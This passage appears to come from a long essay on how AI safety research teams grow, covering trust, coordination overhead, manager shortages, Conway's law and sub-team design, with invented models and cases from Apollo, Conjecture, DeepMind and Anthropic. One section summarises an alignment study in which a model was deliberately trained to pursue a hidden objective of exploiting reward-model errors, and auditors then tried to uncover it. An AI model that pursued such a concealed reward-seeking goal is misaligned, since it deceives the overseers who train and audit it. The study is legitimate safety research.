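It may also fade more slowly in research than in engineering. A bad software design often causes visible trouble within weeks, while a bad research direction can look promising for a year. Interviews that MATS held in late 2025 give some support for this. Organisations said the three-month projects in training programmes were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. If three months isn't long enough to tell, a new researcher may need checking for much longer than it takes to learn the team's tools.

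### Twenty-five people on one problem

When a team at Anthropic had to debug a very tricky issue quickly, people from elsewhere in the company joined in, and at the peak about 25 people were working on related tasks. Kuhn says they could mostly split the work into independent workstreams because they trusted each other's competence and assumed the other parts would get done. In similar situations with less trust, he has seen teams collapse into doubt and arguments about technical direction.

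In the invented model of a growing team, each link between two people takes 5% of each person's time. If 25 people all kept in touch with each other, it would take up the time of 30 people, which is impossible. A group that size can only function if most of its members don't keep in touch with each other. Dividing the task makes that possible in principle, but people who doubt their colleagues' work will keep asking about it.

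Brooks's law would predict trouble here, because the company added people to an urgent job and Brooks thought debugging was largely sequential. But the people who joined were already Anthropic staff, so they presumably had less to learn than new hires and some already had their colleagues' confidence. The problem must also have been easier to divide than the debugging Brooks had in mind. Kuhn mainly credits trust, but he was comparing teams from memory, and a problem that was easy to divide would also have produced fewer arguments.

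By contrast, the engineering team in Kuhn's other case had a tight deadline and built something it thought was unnecessary, because getting permission to drop it would have taken longer than building it. He thinks this might well have been the right decision, given the people and relationships at the time. In the table above, winning over five approvers takes about 27 hours of everyone's time on top of the original decision, so a team in that position would save time by building an unnecessary part that took 20 hours rather than seeking approval to drop it.

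A study of coordination overhead that counted meetings and reviews would have missed this cost, because the team's log would have shown the hours spent on the unnecessary part as engineering. A research team could lose time in the same way if several people had to agree to cancel an experiment, and the team finished it even though nobody believed in it any more.

### Warning signs and remedies

Kuhn lists six signs that a team may have a growing shortage of trust:

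- People pass too many decisions up to someone more senior.
- Too many decisions need deep involvement from many people.
- People worry about whether projects they aren't involved in are on track.
- Leaders often have to investigate individual topics in depth.
- Leaders spend most of their time solving specific problems and too little on making future growth easier.
- Hiring more people doesn't make the leader much less busy.

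These signs can have causes other than a lack of trust. A team with one overworked manager would show at least half of them even if everyone trusted each other completely.

Kuhn thinks that telling people to trust each other more is sometimes the right advice, but that they usually need better evidence about each other. Leaders can explain their thinking to everyone at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave hour-long talks on company strategy roughly every two weeks, and Kuhn says they were very effective at helping staff predict what Amodei would want. Kuhn also recommends regular one-to-one meetings, including with peers, and time away together. Managers who are unsure about someone can give them a trial task and watch it more closely than usual, and should mention small problems early. When there are more projects to oversee, Kuhn suggests recurring meetings where leaders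 set goals and check progress.

Kuhn also advises people who are being closely monitored to accept that they start with incomplete trust, report on their progress more often than seems necessary, and say so promptly when something is going badly. He admits that his first reaction to close monitoring is to get defensive. Someone who reliably asks for help is safer to try out on harder work, because the manager will hear about a problem before it becomes serious.

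All of this takes working time, and some of it takes more as the team grows. An hour-long talk every two weeks takes a little over 1% of each listener's time, however many attend. A half-hour meeting every two weeks with each colleague takes 12% of everyone's time in a team of 20 and 24% in a team of 40. The talk takes far less time, but the speaker doesn't find out whether anybody understood it. Kuhn values one-to-one meetings partly because they show how well the other person is learning to predict your choices.

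A reader of the memo suggested a way to reach many people with fewer relationships, based on experience at the software company Dropbox, where the infrastructure and product engineering teams often clashed. When the leaders of the two groups trusted each other, a product leader could explain to their own engineers why an annoying infrastructure decision made sense. Between two teams of ten, there are 100 possible pairs of people from different teams. This approach needs only one good relationship between the leaders, plus the nine that each leader already has with their own team. But if the two leaders fall out, or one of them leaves, both teams have to start again.

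### Managers for teams of ten to thirty

Someone has to do all this checking and explaining. In the 2024 MATS report, yams, Jones and colleagues sorted people into types. "Iterators" are good at running experiments and learning quickly from them. "Amplifiers" know enough to be useful as researchers but are better as communicators, people managers and project managers. The table shows which types organisations most wanted to hire.

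| Organisation | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |

The smallest organisations usually had little money to spare, and their founders could do the managing themselves. Several growing organisations wanted a manager who also had research vision, but found that people with strong vision tended to be worse at compromise. They chose people who could work with others, since their existing leaders could supply the vision.

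The interviews were anonymous, and yams and colleagues don't say how many people held each view, so the boundaries at 10 and 30 staff are approximate. The interviews also recorded what organisations wanted, which may differ from what would help them. One reader said that asking existing organisations how many original thinkers they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

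In the comments, one of the report's contributors estimated, without data, that a manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. This roughly matches the remarks of many interviewees, who wanted something like 50 more iterators and ten amplifiers to manage them, or five researchers per manager. But the contributor had spent months on those interviews, so the two figures aren't independent.

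The same person credited a manager with about half of the team's output, which makes one manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. This estimate assumes that the organisation couldn't have hired the researchers without the manager, and that it can find them once the manager is in place. The figure of one half is a judgement about how to share the credit. If the researchers would have joined anyway and worked almost as well with less supervision, the manager is worth much less.

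Many organisations instead promote someone who has been there for more than a year. If the estimate is right, a team of ten that makes one of its researchers a manager loses that person's research but can take on at least five more researchers. Colleagues also already know how far to trust that person, which they don't with a manager hired from outside. However, the best candidates for promotion may be researchers the team can hardly spare.

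### Hiring people who need little supervision

When MATS held 23 more interviews at the end of 2025, organisations described a somewhat different shortage. There were too few senior people to supervise the many talented junior researchers entering the field. Each senior researcher could mentor only so many before the quality of supervision fell, which held back hiring even at organisations that had the money.

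These organisations responded by hiring mainly experienced people who could set their own research agendas and contribute straight away. They relied most on the opinion of a trusted colleague who had worked directly with the candidate. The problem Kuhn describes also arises here, before the hire, because an organisation that can't spare time to test people's judgement looks for candidates whose judgement someone else has already tested.

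That makes sense for each organisation, but it may prolong the shortage. Junior researchers become senior partly by working under supervision, so if nobody hires them, fewer people will be able to supervise in a few years. To get out of this, some organisations wanted to observe candidates for longer than three months, while others preferred four-week trials that would let them assess four or five times as many people.

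MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study". It also runs a training programme, so it has an interest in one of the findings, that such programmes play a crucial part in hiring. According to the interviews, some larger organisations could supervise more people but were held up by internal rules about how many they could employ, a limit that better managers or more trust would not remove.

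80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) calls research management "a substantial bottleneck" and says the field needs people who have managed and grown teams of more than 30. Such people are scarce partly because those who care about AI safety usually want to do research rather than manage other people's. The article only weakly confirms the two sets of interviews, because it is based on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, who worked on both, though other leaders in the field had told 80,000 Hours similar things.

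The article and the late-2025 interviews point to different remedies. According to 80,000 Hours, a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and former project managers or executive coaches can do the job well. If so, organisations can hire from the large pool of experienced managers outside the field. But a good project manager may be unable to tell a junior researcher that an experiment can't answer the question. Organisations told MATS they lacked this kind of supervision, and people who can provide it take years to train. Anthropic seems to want some of both, since its 2026 advertisement for an interpretability manager asked for a technical background.

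### What slowed Apollo Research and Conjecture

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, grew from seven to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. This raised the number of possible links between pairs of staff from 21 to 105. Yet Apollo Research (2024) reported that new employees were typically ready to contribute to its main projects within one or two weeks, and credited the processes it had set up before hiring them.

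In the invented example of a team that grows from five to eight people, halving the four-week ramp-up would move the break-even point from 11.5 weeks to just under six. Good preparation might therefore matter more than the rate of growth. *Productivity in the age of hypergrowth*, an essay about software engineering, similarly argues that at high hiring rates each new person adds very little and can even reduce output, especially when training is weak.

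Apollo's figure comes from an annual update in which it also asked for donations, and someone who is ready to contribute may still need supervision. But Apollo was open about what had gone wrong. Leaders had spent a significant part of their time raising money, which left less for the work. Some projects had been too broad. One team tried to develop both a new interpretability framework and a method based on it in about nine months, which made it hard to check the parts separately and delayed any sign of whether the combination worked. Apollo had also kept its interpretability research private for six months, and the lack of outside feedback did more harm than it expected.

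By December 2024, Apollo Research had hired five more people, reduced the scope of its projects and started sharing work earlier. Its *18-month update* (2024) says these changes dealt with most of its earlier challenges. However, fundraising was still taking leaders away from technical work and management. An organisation can therefore have managers and still be short of management, if they have to spend their time on something else. Growth can add to the problem, because a larger payroll means raising more money. A reliable long-term funder might have improved supervision at Apollo more than another manager would have.

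Conjecture, an alignment company that started with eight people in March 2022, says in *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) that fundraising took up senior people's time, and that spending a few months making its research easier for funders to follow slowed progress. It also says it polished its work too much, partly to avoid embarrassment. By its own reckoning, its interpretability team learned more in two months than in the previous six after the company's teams switched from long investigations to much shorter cycles. Conjecture attributes this improvement to the way the team worked rather than to having more people.

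Conjecture doesn't say that headcount slowed it down, but *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* says the company expanded before it had promising results, and that this would make it harder to change direction. Redwood's leaders later admitted to the same mistake, but the criticism of Conjecture is a prediction by outsiders. Conjecture's retrospective gives some evidence against that prediction, since the company had by then changed its methods and narrowed its agenda. But it was still hiring for at least nine jobs, so a harder test of the prediction may have come later.

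### What another manager can't fix

A researcher waiting for an answer may not be able to tell whether the delay comes from a shortage of managers or from coordination overhead. Hiring another manager can help if the researcher is waiting for one overworked person. If several people have to agree, or a change affects other people's work, a new manager may help a little but could also become one more person to consult.

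Suppose 20 researchers each need three hours of supervision a week, and their lead has 20 hours to give. The lead can properly supervise six or seven of them, and the rest wait or go without. Two more managers with 20 hours each would remove the shortage, once the lead had learned how far to trust them. However, a decision that affects all three groups would then need three people's approval instead of one. By the figures in the earlier table, this raises the time spent on that decision from about six hours to about 14. The team is still much better off if most decisions affect only one group, but if most affect all three, delays in approval replace delays in supervision.

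Splitting up the manager's job can also ease a shortage of managers. Google DeepMind had made its management jobs less demanding by separating people managers from research leads, according to yams and colleagues. But the main difficulty there, as described by Rohin Shah, who heads its AGI safety and alignment work, is closer to coordination overhead itself.

In an interview for 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Shah told Rob Wiblin that his team knows what it needs to do but finds it hard to put into practice. Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of model weights for Gemini that meets perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, running fast and working in many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make one of the others worse. Shah says the company could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at a time because each takes so long.

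More managers on the safety team would not reduce the number of requirements. A good project manager could handle some discussions with other teams and free up researchers' time, but somebody would still have to check that the change hadn't broken anything else. The overhead in this case exists because the parts of the product depend closely on each other, so even a very small safety team would face it.

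It has affected whom the team hires. Shah told 80,000 Hours that, compared with one or two years earlier, the team needed more people who want to do the obvious thing and get it into the product, and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Software engineering had become more important relative to machine-learning research. This was his own opinion, and he didn't say how much time the team loses to coordination.

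It also affects which safety measures are practical. In Shah's example, a method that combines reading the model's internal activity with changing the software around the model involves many teams. A monitor that runs while the model is in use and alerts people when it finds something is much easier to introduce. So are new evaluations, and training data whose developers have already tested it for side effects. Filters outside the model are easier to update than the model itself, but Shah says they can't solve every problem, so his team has to use the slower process for the rest.

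## Does the research come to mirror the organisation chart?

According to Shah, a safety method that involves many teams at Google DeepMind is harder to introduce than one that works largely by itself. How a company divides its people can therefore affect which methods it uses. Conway's law is the more general claim that organisations design systems that mirror their own communication structures. If it holds for research, splitting a growing team into groups will change what the team studies as well as how fast it works.

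Researchers have tested Conway's law on software and manufactured products. For alignment teams, the only evidence is a few published descriptions, one joint project and some testimony, so any claim that goes beyond these is an inference.

### Conway's argument

In a 1968 article, which Softpanorama's *Conway law* reprints in full, Conway argued that somebody needs a rough idea of a design's parts before the work can be divided. That idea determines which groups exist, and each group then looks for solutions only within its own part. Conway concluded that no design group is "both organized and unbiased".

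Next he considered any two parts of the finished system. If they work together, the people who designed them must have agreed on how the parts would connect. So if someone draws the system and then the organisation as points joined by lines, every line in the first drawing has a matching line in the second. Where one group designed several parts, those parts become a single point in the second drawing.

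In one of his examples, a research contractor had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate code into machine instructions. It assigned five to COBOL and three to ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

Conway's argument shows that if two parts connect, their designers must have talked, but people can talk every day and still build separate things. In a footnote, Conway conceded that his claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. The *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article, as Conway recalls, on the grounds that he had not proved his thesis.

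Parts of a project can also affect each other when the teams building them have not coordinated. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team used metric units and another used US customary units.

Conway thought large organisations would show the effect more strongly because they are less flexible. A team of six can quickly redraw its internal boundaries, but a team of 60 has managers, job titles and hiring plans that depend on those boundaries.

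### Firms and volunteers write the same program

*Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) compared programs that do the same job but come from different kinds of organisation. Small teams who mostly worked for one firm at one site wrote some of the programs, and open-source volunteers who rarely met wrote the others. If Conway was right, the volunteers' programs should have fewer connections between their parts.

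The study measured connections by "propagation cost", the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, either directly or through a chain of other files. In an example with six files, A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. There are only five direct connections, but a change to F could affect E, C and A. If every file also counts as affecting itself, 15 of the 36 possible pairs are connected, which gives a propagation cost of 42%.

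| Type of program | Open-source community | Firm or small team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The community's program had the lower cost in every pair. According to the abstract, the costs differ by up to a factor of eight, but the largest ratio within a pair in these results is about six.

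The open-source spreadsheet, Gnumeric, has by far the highest propagation cost in its column. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40% of the changes to it and four people about 70%. For the Apache web server, whose propagation cost is below 1%, the top four made less than a quarter. Gnumeric was nominally open-source, but a small group had built most of it, and its structure looks more like that of a firm's product.

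This supports Conway's law, though it doesn't show what caused the pattern. Volunteers who rarely talk may end up building separate parts. But an open-source project also needs separate parts to attract volunteers, who won't join if they have to understand the whole program first. Its founders may therefore choose such a design, or volunteers may ignore projects that lack one. MacCormack and colleagues think several of these mechanisms operate together. The design may also shape the organisation, which reverses Conway's law. Gnumeric went from more than 50 contributors a year to between 10 and 15, and they suggest its tangled design may have driven people away.

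The sample is also small, because firms seldom let outsiders read their code. The two kinds of organisation differ in goals, location and authority as well as communication, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. It matched programs by type and size without checking that they did exactly the same things.

### Failures in Windows

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, asked whether the organisation behind a piece of software predicts its failures. They studied 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up a program, from Microsoft's Windows Vista. For each binary they calculated eight measures, including how many engineers had worked on it, how many of them had since left, and the level of the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made at least three-quarters of the edits.

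They used these measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release, then repeated this with five better-known kinds of data. Precision is the share of predicted failures that occurred, and recall is the share of actual failures that the model predicted.

| Data used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
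| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational data did best on both counts. However, one of the eight organisational measures is the number of edits to a binary, which also appears in the model based on code changes and has little to do with the organisation chart. Difficult binaries may also attract more engineers, so the engineers need not have caused the failures. The study also didn't test whether the structure of Windows copied the structure of Microsoft. It shows that scattered responsibility is a warning sign, which is useful to a manager but is a different claim from Conway's.

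### A review of 142 studies

*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviews 142 studies of whether ties between people match the technical dependencies in their work. These ties include communication, working at the same site and having the same employer. Of the 50 that looked for this match within and between firms, 35 found it, 11 found it in part and four did not.

Of 18 studies of open collaborative projects, most of them software, only five found the match and ten did not. In some projects, short-lived groups worked closely together. In others, a core of developers contributed to many parts. This is compatible with the matched pairs above, because a community's program can have fewer connections between its parts than a firm's even if the people working on connected parts have no lasting tie. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools allow new ways of coordinating without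 the usual ties.

They also asked whether organisations did better when the structures matched. The table counts the outcomes for firms.

| Ties match dependencies | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 21 | 6 |
| Partly | 20 | 0 |
| No | 13 | 10 |

In the firms with a partial match, people usually knew about more of the system than they were responsible for. None of these firms did poorly, but that may be because management researchers like to study successful companies.

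In all ten failures in the bottom row, managers divided the work on a product into separate parts before they understood how the parts affected each other, and then had to deal with the connections as they appeared. Ford, for example, tried to hand the design and testing of whole car modules to its suppliers quickly and failed, while Hyundai went more slowly and seemed to be succeeding.

Five of the six failures in the top row had the opposite cause, which Colfer and Baldwin call the mirroring "trap". The organisation suited the current design so well that it missed a new one. For example, makers of the equipment that prints circuits onto chips had groups that matched their existing machines, so they couldn't see the advantages of connecting the same components in a different way.

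Exploratory teams risk both kinds of failure, because they often don't know how their questions are related when they divide them up, and those relationships may change.

### From products to research questions

Conway counted theories among the systems he described. For example, an investigation of a plane crash combines smaller theories about the flight path, the radio messages and the damage, and these have to agree with each other.

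The parts of a research agenda are its questions, methods, datasets and tools. Two parts are connected if work on one depends on the other, as when a method needs a dataset with particular labels. Conway's argument implies that problems between two teams will get less work than equally important problems inside one team.

Suppose one team makes model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw, and another builds tools for reading a model's internal activity. The first can study how flaws arise, and the second can improve its tools on ordinary models. Testing whether the tools can find the flaws involves both teams. Each may reasonably expect the other to start, and management will not hold either lead responsible if nobody does.

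A missing connection is easier to overlook in research than in a product. Someone eventually finds out when two parts of a spacecraft don't fit together, but when nobody connects two lines of research, the paper that would have combined them isn't written.

The analogy is weak where Conway assumed that designers have to negotiate how their parts connect, because a researcher can often use another team's published method or dataset without speaking to that team. Outsiders can also work on a problem that a company's own teams neglect. The prediction should therefore hold best for work that depends on things teams don't publish, such as the weights of production models, internal tools and unwritten knowledge of what has already failed.

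Mirroring should also be weaker where research questions change quickly. *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis*, a study of 100 components used by three air-conditioning firms, found that firms exchanged less information with suppliers of loosely connected components where the product's design was stable. An exploratory team's agenda may change too quickly for the structure of its research to match that of the organisation.

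### What outsiders can see

Anthropic's research page lists separate teams for alignment, interpretability and societal impacts, among others, and groups much of the company's published research under the same names. This match is weak evidence of mirroring, because almost any organisation would label a paper by the team that wrote it, and the labels don't show which questions nobody studied.

Counting joint papers wouldn't show whether the team structure shapes the research. Two teams of ten have 190 possible pairs of researchers, 100 of them with one person from each team. If pairs formed at random, 53% of two-author papers would have an author from each team. The real share is probably much lower, but people in the same team also tend to share interests and skills, so they would often work together even if the teams didn't exist.

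A better test would start with outside experts listing important open questions without knowing the organisation chart. Somebody else could then mark which questions need two teams. If those questions received less work than others of similar importance and difficulty, Conway's prediction would have real support.

Some testimony suggests that research does come to mirror the organisation chart. Shah's account is one example, although he was describing how safety measures get into a product rather than which questions researchers choose. Another is the working group that Anthropic's interpretability and pretraining teams shared in 2024. The teams created it to deal with a problem that crossed the boundary between them, but they had noticed the problem, so the boundary hadn't hidden it.

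### The hidden-objective audit

Two teams can work together on a problem that lies between them, as a project from March 2025 shows. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) examined whether investigators could discover that a model had an aim its developers didn't want. Anthropic presented the paper as the work of its alignment and interpretability teams. Jan Leike, who led alignment research, and Chris Olah, who led interpretability research, were both coauthors.

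The researchers first made a model with a hidden objective. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers and makes some systematic mistakes. The researchers taught their model about a range of these mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that this training had not rewarded, which suggested it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

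Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it. In a second study, researchers who knew the objective compared eight auditing techniques.

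As in the earlier example, the project combined the two specialities by using one side's flawed model to test the other's tools. But the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, and the lack of either could explain its failure.

The design also made part of the coordination simple. Investigators were not allowed to know anything about how the model got its objective, so they could not discuss the most important part of the work with its makers. The two sides shared only a model, some data and a set of rules. Software designers call this information hiding. People can work separately if the internal decisions in each part are hidden from those working on the others and the connection between the parts is clear. A joint project in which both sides had to revise the main idea every week would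 have needed far more conversation.

The two teams must still have agreed on the training, the rules and who would take part. Anthropic does not appear to have published how long that took or who first proposed the project. One successful collaboration can't show how many others never started, but it does rule out a strict version of Conway's law in which a boundary between teams prevents them from working together.

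### Which came first?

Teams may resemble the research because someone drew their boundaries around existing problems. *Architectural Correspondence or Architectural Misting* quotes a 1996 paper in which Sanchez and Mahoney argued that "products design organizations", since a product's design determines who needs to coordinate with whom. Sorkun and Furlan (2017) reviewed work on how products shape organisations and found that the effect depends on six factors, including how quickly the components' technology changes.

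In Conway's own account, a rough design first determines the groups, and the groups then limit which later designs people can pursue. A research lead might create an interpretability team because the subject is already promising, and that team might then keep working on it after it has stopped being promising.

At Redwood and Anthropic, the two organisations with the best-documented histories, research directions usually seem to have come before the team structure. Redwood split its staff between two directions after choosing to work on both, and people left when it lost faith in those directions. Anthropic's interpretability team was publishing on dictionary learning before it described having a group for it. But the REMIX programme made it harder for Redwood to drop its interpretability plan once its leaders began to doubt it.

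A reorganisation could help distinguish between the two explanations, especially if it happened for a reason unrelated to the research, such as a manager leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pairs of researchers separated by a reorganisation started 12 joint projects in the year before and five in the year after, while pairs who stayed together went from 12 to ten. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the new boundary prevented about five projects. But if the separated pairs had already been starting fewer joint projects for a year before the reorganisation, it probably followed a change in the research.

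The count would have to exclude projects already under way and be taken late enough for new ones to have appeared. Even then, a lack of change would be hard to interpret. *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs* (2022), an essay by a software practitioner, argues that a design changes to match a new organisation only as far as the design is flexible. It cites a client's chief technology officer, who said that the system had not changed after a reorganisation. A research group that has spent two years building tools for one method may keep using that method however the group is reorganised.

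None of the studies described here follows a research group through a reorganisation in this way. An AI company could do it with records it already has, such as project proposals, team lists and the dates when people changed teams. Outsiders mainly see the finished papers, which may appear a year after the researchers chose the topic and leave out the proposals that nobody took up.

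## What do pods and sub-teams save, and what do they cost?

When managers divide a growing team into sub-teams or pods, they usually do it to save time. Sub-teams are formal divisions with their own lead or manager. Pods are small groups, usually of fewer than ten people, that each own one line of work and settle most decisions internally. Nobody has measured how much time alignment teams save this way. The estimates below use invented numbers, and most of the evidence about real teams is testimony or recruiting material.

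### Twelve people in three groups

In the invented model of a growing team, twelve people who all keep in touch have 66 links. Each link takes 5% of both people's time, so together the links use up 6.6 people's worth of time and leave a useful output of 5.4. If the twelve instead form three groups of four, and only the leads talk to anyone outside their own group, there are 21 links, six within each group and three among the leads. Useful output rises to 9.9, an increase of over 80%.

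| How twelve people divide | Links | Useful output | Share of a lead's time spent on links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 66 | 5.4 | 55% |
| Two groups of six | 31 | 8.9 | 30% |
| Three groups of four | 21 | 9.9 | 25% |
| Four groups of three | 18 | 10.2 | 25% |
| Six pairs | 21 | 9.9 | 30% |

Most of the gain comes from dividing the team at all, and the size of the groups matters less. A single team gains nothing from adding people after its tenth or eleventh member, but a team divided into groups of four could keep growing until it had 18 groups, or 72 people. At that point, each lead would spend all their time maintaining 20 links.

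The comparison overstates the benefit of dividing the team into groups, because few teams of twelve maintain all 66 links. If the undivided team maintained only half of them, it would produce 8.7, and dividing it would add only 14%.

### What the model leaves out

Conversations keep people from doing the same work twice. Two groups that don't talk may write the same tool or repeat the same failed experiment. The model leaves this out and treats conversations only as reducing output, so it predicts that twelve people would produce the most if they never spoke. The three groups lose their advantage over a fully connected team if duplication wastes 45% of their output, and they lose their advantage over a team that keeps up half its links if it wastes 12%.

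Results are also less likely to reach people in other groups. A finding has to pass from a researcher to their lead, then to the other group's lead, then to the person who could use it. If each conversation has an 80% chance of getting the useful part across (another invented figure), that person receives it only about 51% of the time.

Work can pile up waiting for a sub-team's lead. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he takes on eight trainee researchers about every six months through MATS, puts them in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, which lets him see all four pairs in one evening. But he said he isn't very good at getting people to move on, so he had about 16 trainees at the time, which he called "kind of an issue". Delays grow faster than the workload. If requests arrive at random and take an hour each on average, a standard queueing formula gives an average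 wait of one hour when the lead is busy half the time and nine hours when the lead is busy 90% of the time.

Nanda also advises outsiders to contact someone who joined his team in the past year, because that person has more time than he does and can pass on anything promising. People in one group could likewise contact a newer member of another, but each extra link would reduce output by 0.1 units.

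People may also find it hard to move when a direction fails. Suppose one of the three groups closes and its members split evenly, two to each remaining group. If they take four weeks to learn the new work, and each uses half of a colleague's time while learning, the team's output falls to 3.9 for those weeks and then settles at 8.9. A fully connected team would have stayed at 5.4, assuming its members knew enough about each other's work to switch at once. The divided team makes up the difference less than two weeks after the retraining ends, so retraining is a weak argument against groups. The bigger obstacle may be that a lead who admits the direction has failed could lose the group.

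Some leads do change their team's direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team of about eight people at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and turned to work it could test on current models and connect to specific safety goals. The team moved together, so its members could keep the same colleagues while they learned a new plan, which is easier than closing a group and dispersing its members.

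### Five ways to divide the work

No alignment team seems to call its own groups pods. Anthropic uses the word "subteams", as DeepMind did in 2022. A 2025 review of the field by Arb Research lists OpenAI's groups as safety "teams". LASR Labs, a London research programme, has "teams of 4". The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | How it works | Who decides | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
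| Standing sub-teams | Each lasting group owns a subject or a stage of the work | The group's lead | Questions that fall between groups |
| Separate research leads and people managers | One person directs the research and another looks after staff and plans | The lead on science, the manager on staffing | Disagreements between the two |
| Temporary project groups | Researchers join up for one project | The researchers, if their manager agrees | Necessary work that nobody chooses |
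| Supervised teams of about four | An experienced researcher guides a short project | The team and its supervisor | Questions that outlast the project |
| New organisations | Founders start a separate group | The founders, within what funders will support | Work that needs a company's models |

In 2022, DeepMind's two sub-teams each handled one stage of the work. The Alignment team came up with approaches and ran many small projects at once. The Scalable Alignment team ran fewer, more focused projects to try to make the most promising approaches work on the strongest models. The Alignment team judged whether an idea might scale mainly by conceptual argument, which let it work much faster but gave it less useful feedback from reality. A team that handled both stages could have learned sooner that an idea failed on large models, but it would probably have tried fewer ideas.

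By February 2025 the two had become one team at Google DeepMind, divided differently. One part worked on alignment methods, including interpretability, and the other on the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A small engineering sub-team supported all the researchers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this sub-team had been "super impactful", even though one might expect a mature technology company to have nothing left to improve. The sub-team serves everyone without following every research question, so it avoids much of the difficulty of a boundary between subjects.

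There is less evidence that Google DeepMind separates research leads from people managers than that Anthropic pairs technical leads with team managers. The claim about Google DeepMind comes from yams and colleagues, and the company doesn't appear to have published an account of the arrangement. Nanda calls Rohin Shah his manager, and Shah also helps decide which research goes ahead. Google DeepMind also advertised for a *Research Engineering Manager*, outside Shah's team, who would both manage engineers and set the technical vision. So the company combines the roles in at least some places.

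Shah's team forms temporary groups around projects. In Google DeepMind's February 2025 recruiting post, he wrote that researchers generally choose their own work, as long as they can convince him that it could make AI safer and can find enough collaborators. DeepMind's Alignment team had a similar rule in 2022. People can leave a weak project without waiting for a reorganisation, and if bureaucracy holds up one project, they can work on another. But Shah admits that it is hard to say how the team sets its priorities, because they emerge from many people's views. He guesses that his own views account for about half, though he calls that number made up.

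Good work can therefore get stuck either because Shah isn't persuaded or because the idea appeals to only one person. The team assigns tasks somewhat more often in its Frontier Safety work, perhaps because the company has publicly committed to doing it. For important projects that don't suit the company, Shah is more likely to suggest an outside collaboration. In the previous year, about ten team members had supervised roughly 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. An outside researcher may need only one contact on the team, so this adds far less overhead than hiring 50 people, though the team also has less say over what the researchers do later.

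LASR Labs ran a 12-week programme in 2024 in which each team of four wrote a paper. An experienced researcher supervised the science and LASR provided management, so teams didn't have to appoint a supervisor or manager from among their members. In the previous round, four of the five groups had papers accepted at workshops or conferences. That is a good record for short projects, but the format favours questions that a team can answer in 12 weeks. Each round also starts with new people, so the programme has to repeat the ramp-up.

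### New organisations instead of larger ones

Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023, soon after starting Apollo Research, that the field needed more organisations because the existing ones couldn't absorb its talent fast enough. He estimated that there were between two and 20 times as many capable people as places for them, though he had no solid method for the estimate and said that founding an organisation had biased him. He thought most people should normally join an existing group and help it grow.

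His case depends on how fast the field has to grow. He thought a handful of existing organisations could manage tenfold growth in four years, which is 78% a year, but that tenfold growth in two years, or 216% a year, would probably need new ones. Even the slower rate is far above Vyssotsky's 30% ceiling, at which tenfold growth takes almost nine years. In the post from Google DeepMind, Shah similarly guessed that if a team grows by more than about 25% in a short enough time, adding another person can do more harm than good. New organisations let the field add people without putting this strain on existing ones.

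Critics of this idea said the field lacked research agendas and mentors rather than organisations. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead by trying, and that a new group can begin by replicating or extending other people's work. Redwood's history is a reason for caution, since its leaders hired before they knew what research they wanted to do. But Hobbhahn suggested starting with two to five people for six months and disbanding if it didn't work out. That would take at most two and a half person-years, and he thought many of those people would otherwise have had no job in AI safety.

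New organisations have to repeat a lot of administration. They must also raise money, which took up much of the leaders' time at Apollo. And they still need some of the conversations that a larger organisation would need. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a company's own safety team knows which tests matter to the people who build its products, such as how often a monitor flags harmless requests. Outsiders who want a company to use their work should therefore talk to its researchers throughout a project, as he says Redwood and the evaluation group METR do.

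*Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes a new London team of eight within the non-profit Arcadia Impact, which also runs LASR Labs. Creating the team fell between founding an organisation and enlarging one. The team has three main projects and works closely with the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. The founders hired seven researchers to start at the same time, which they call highly unusual.

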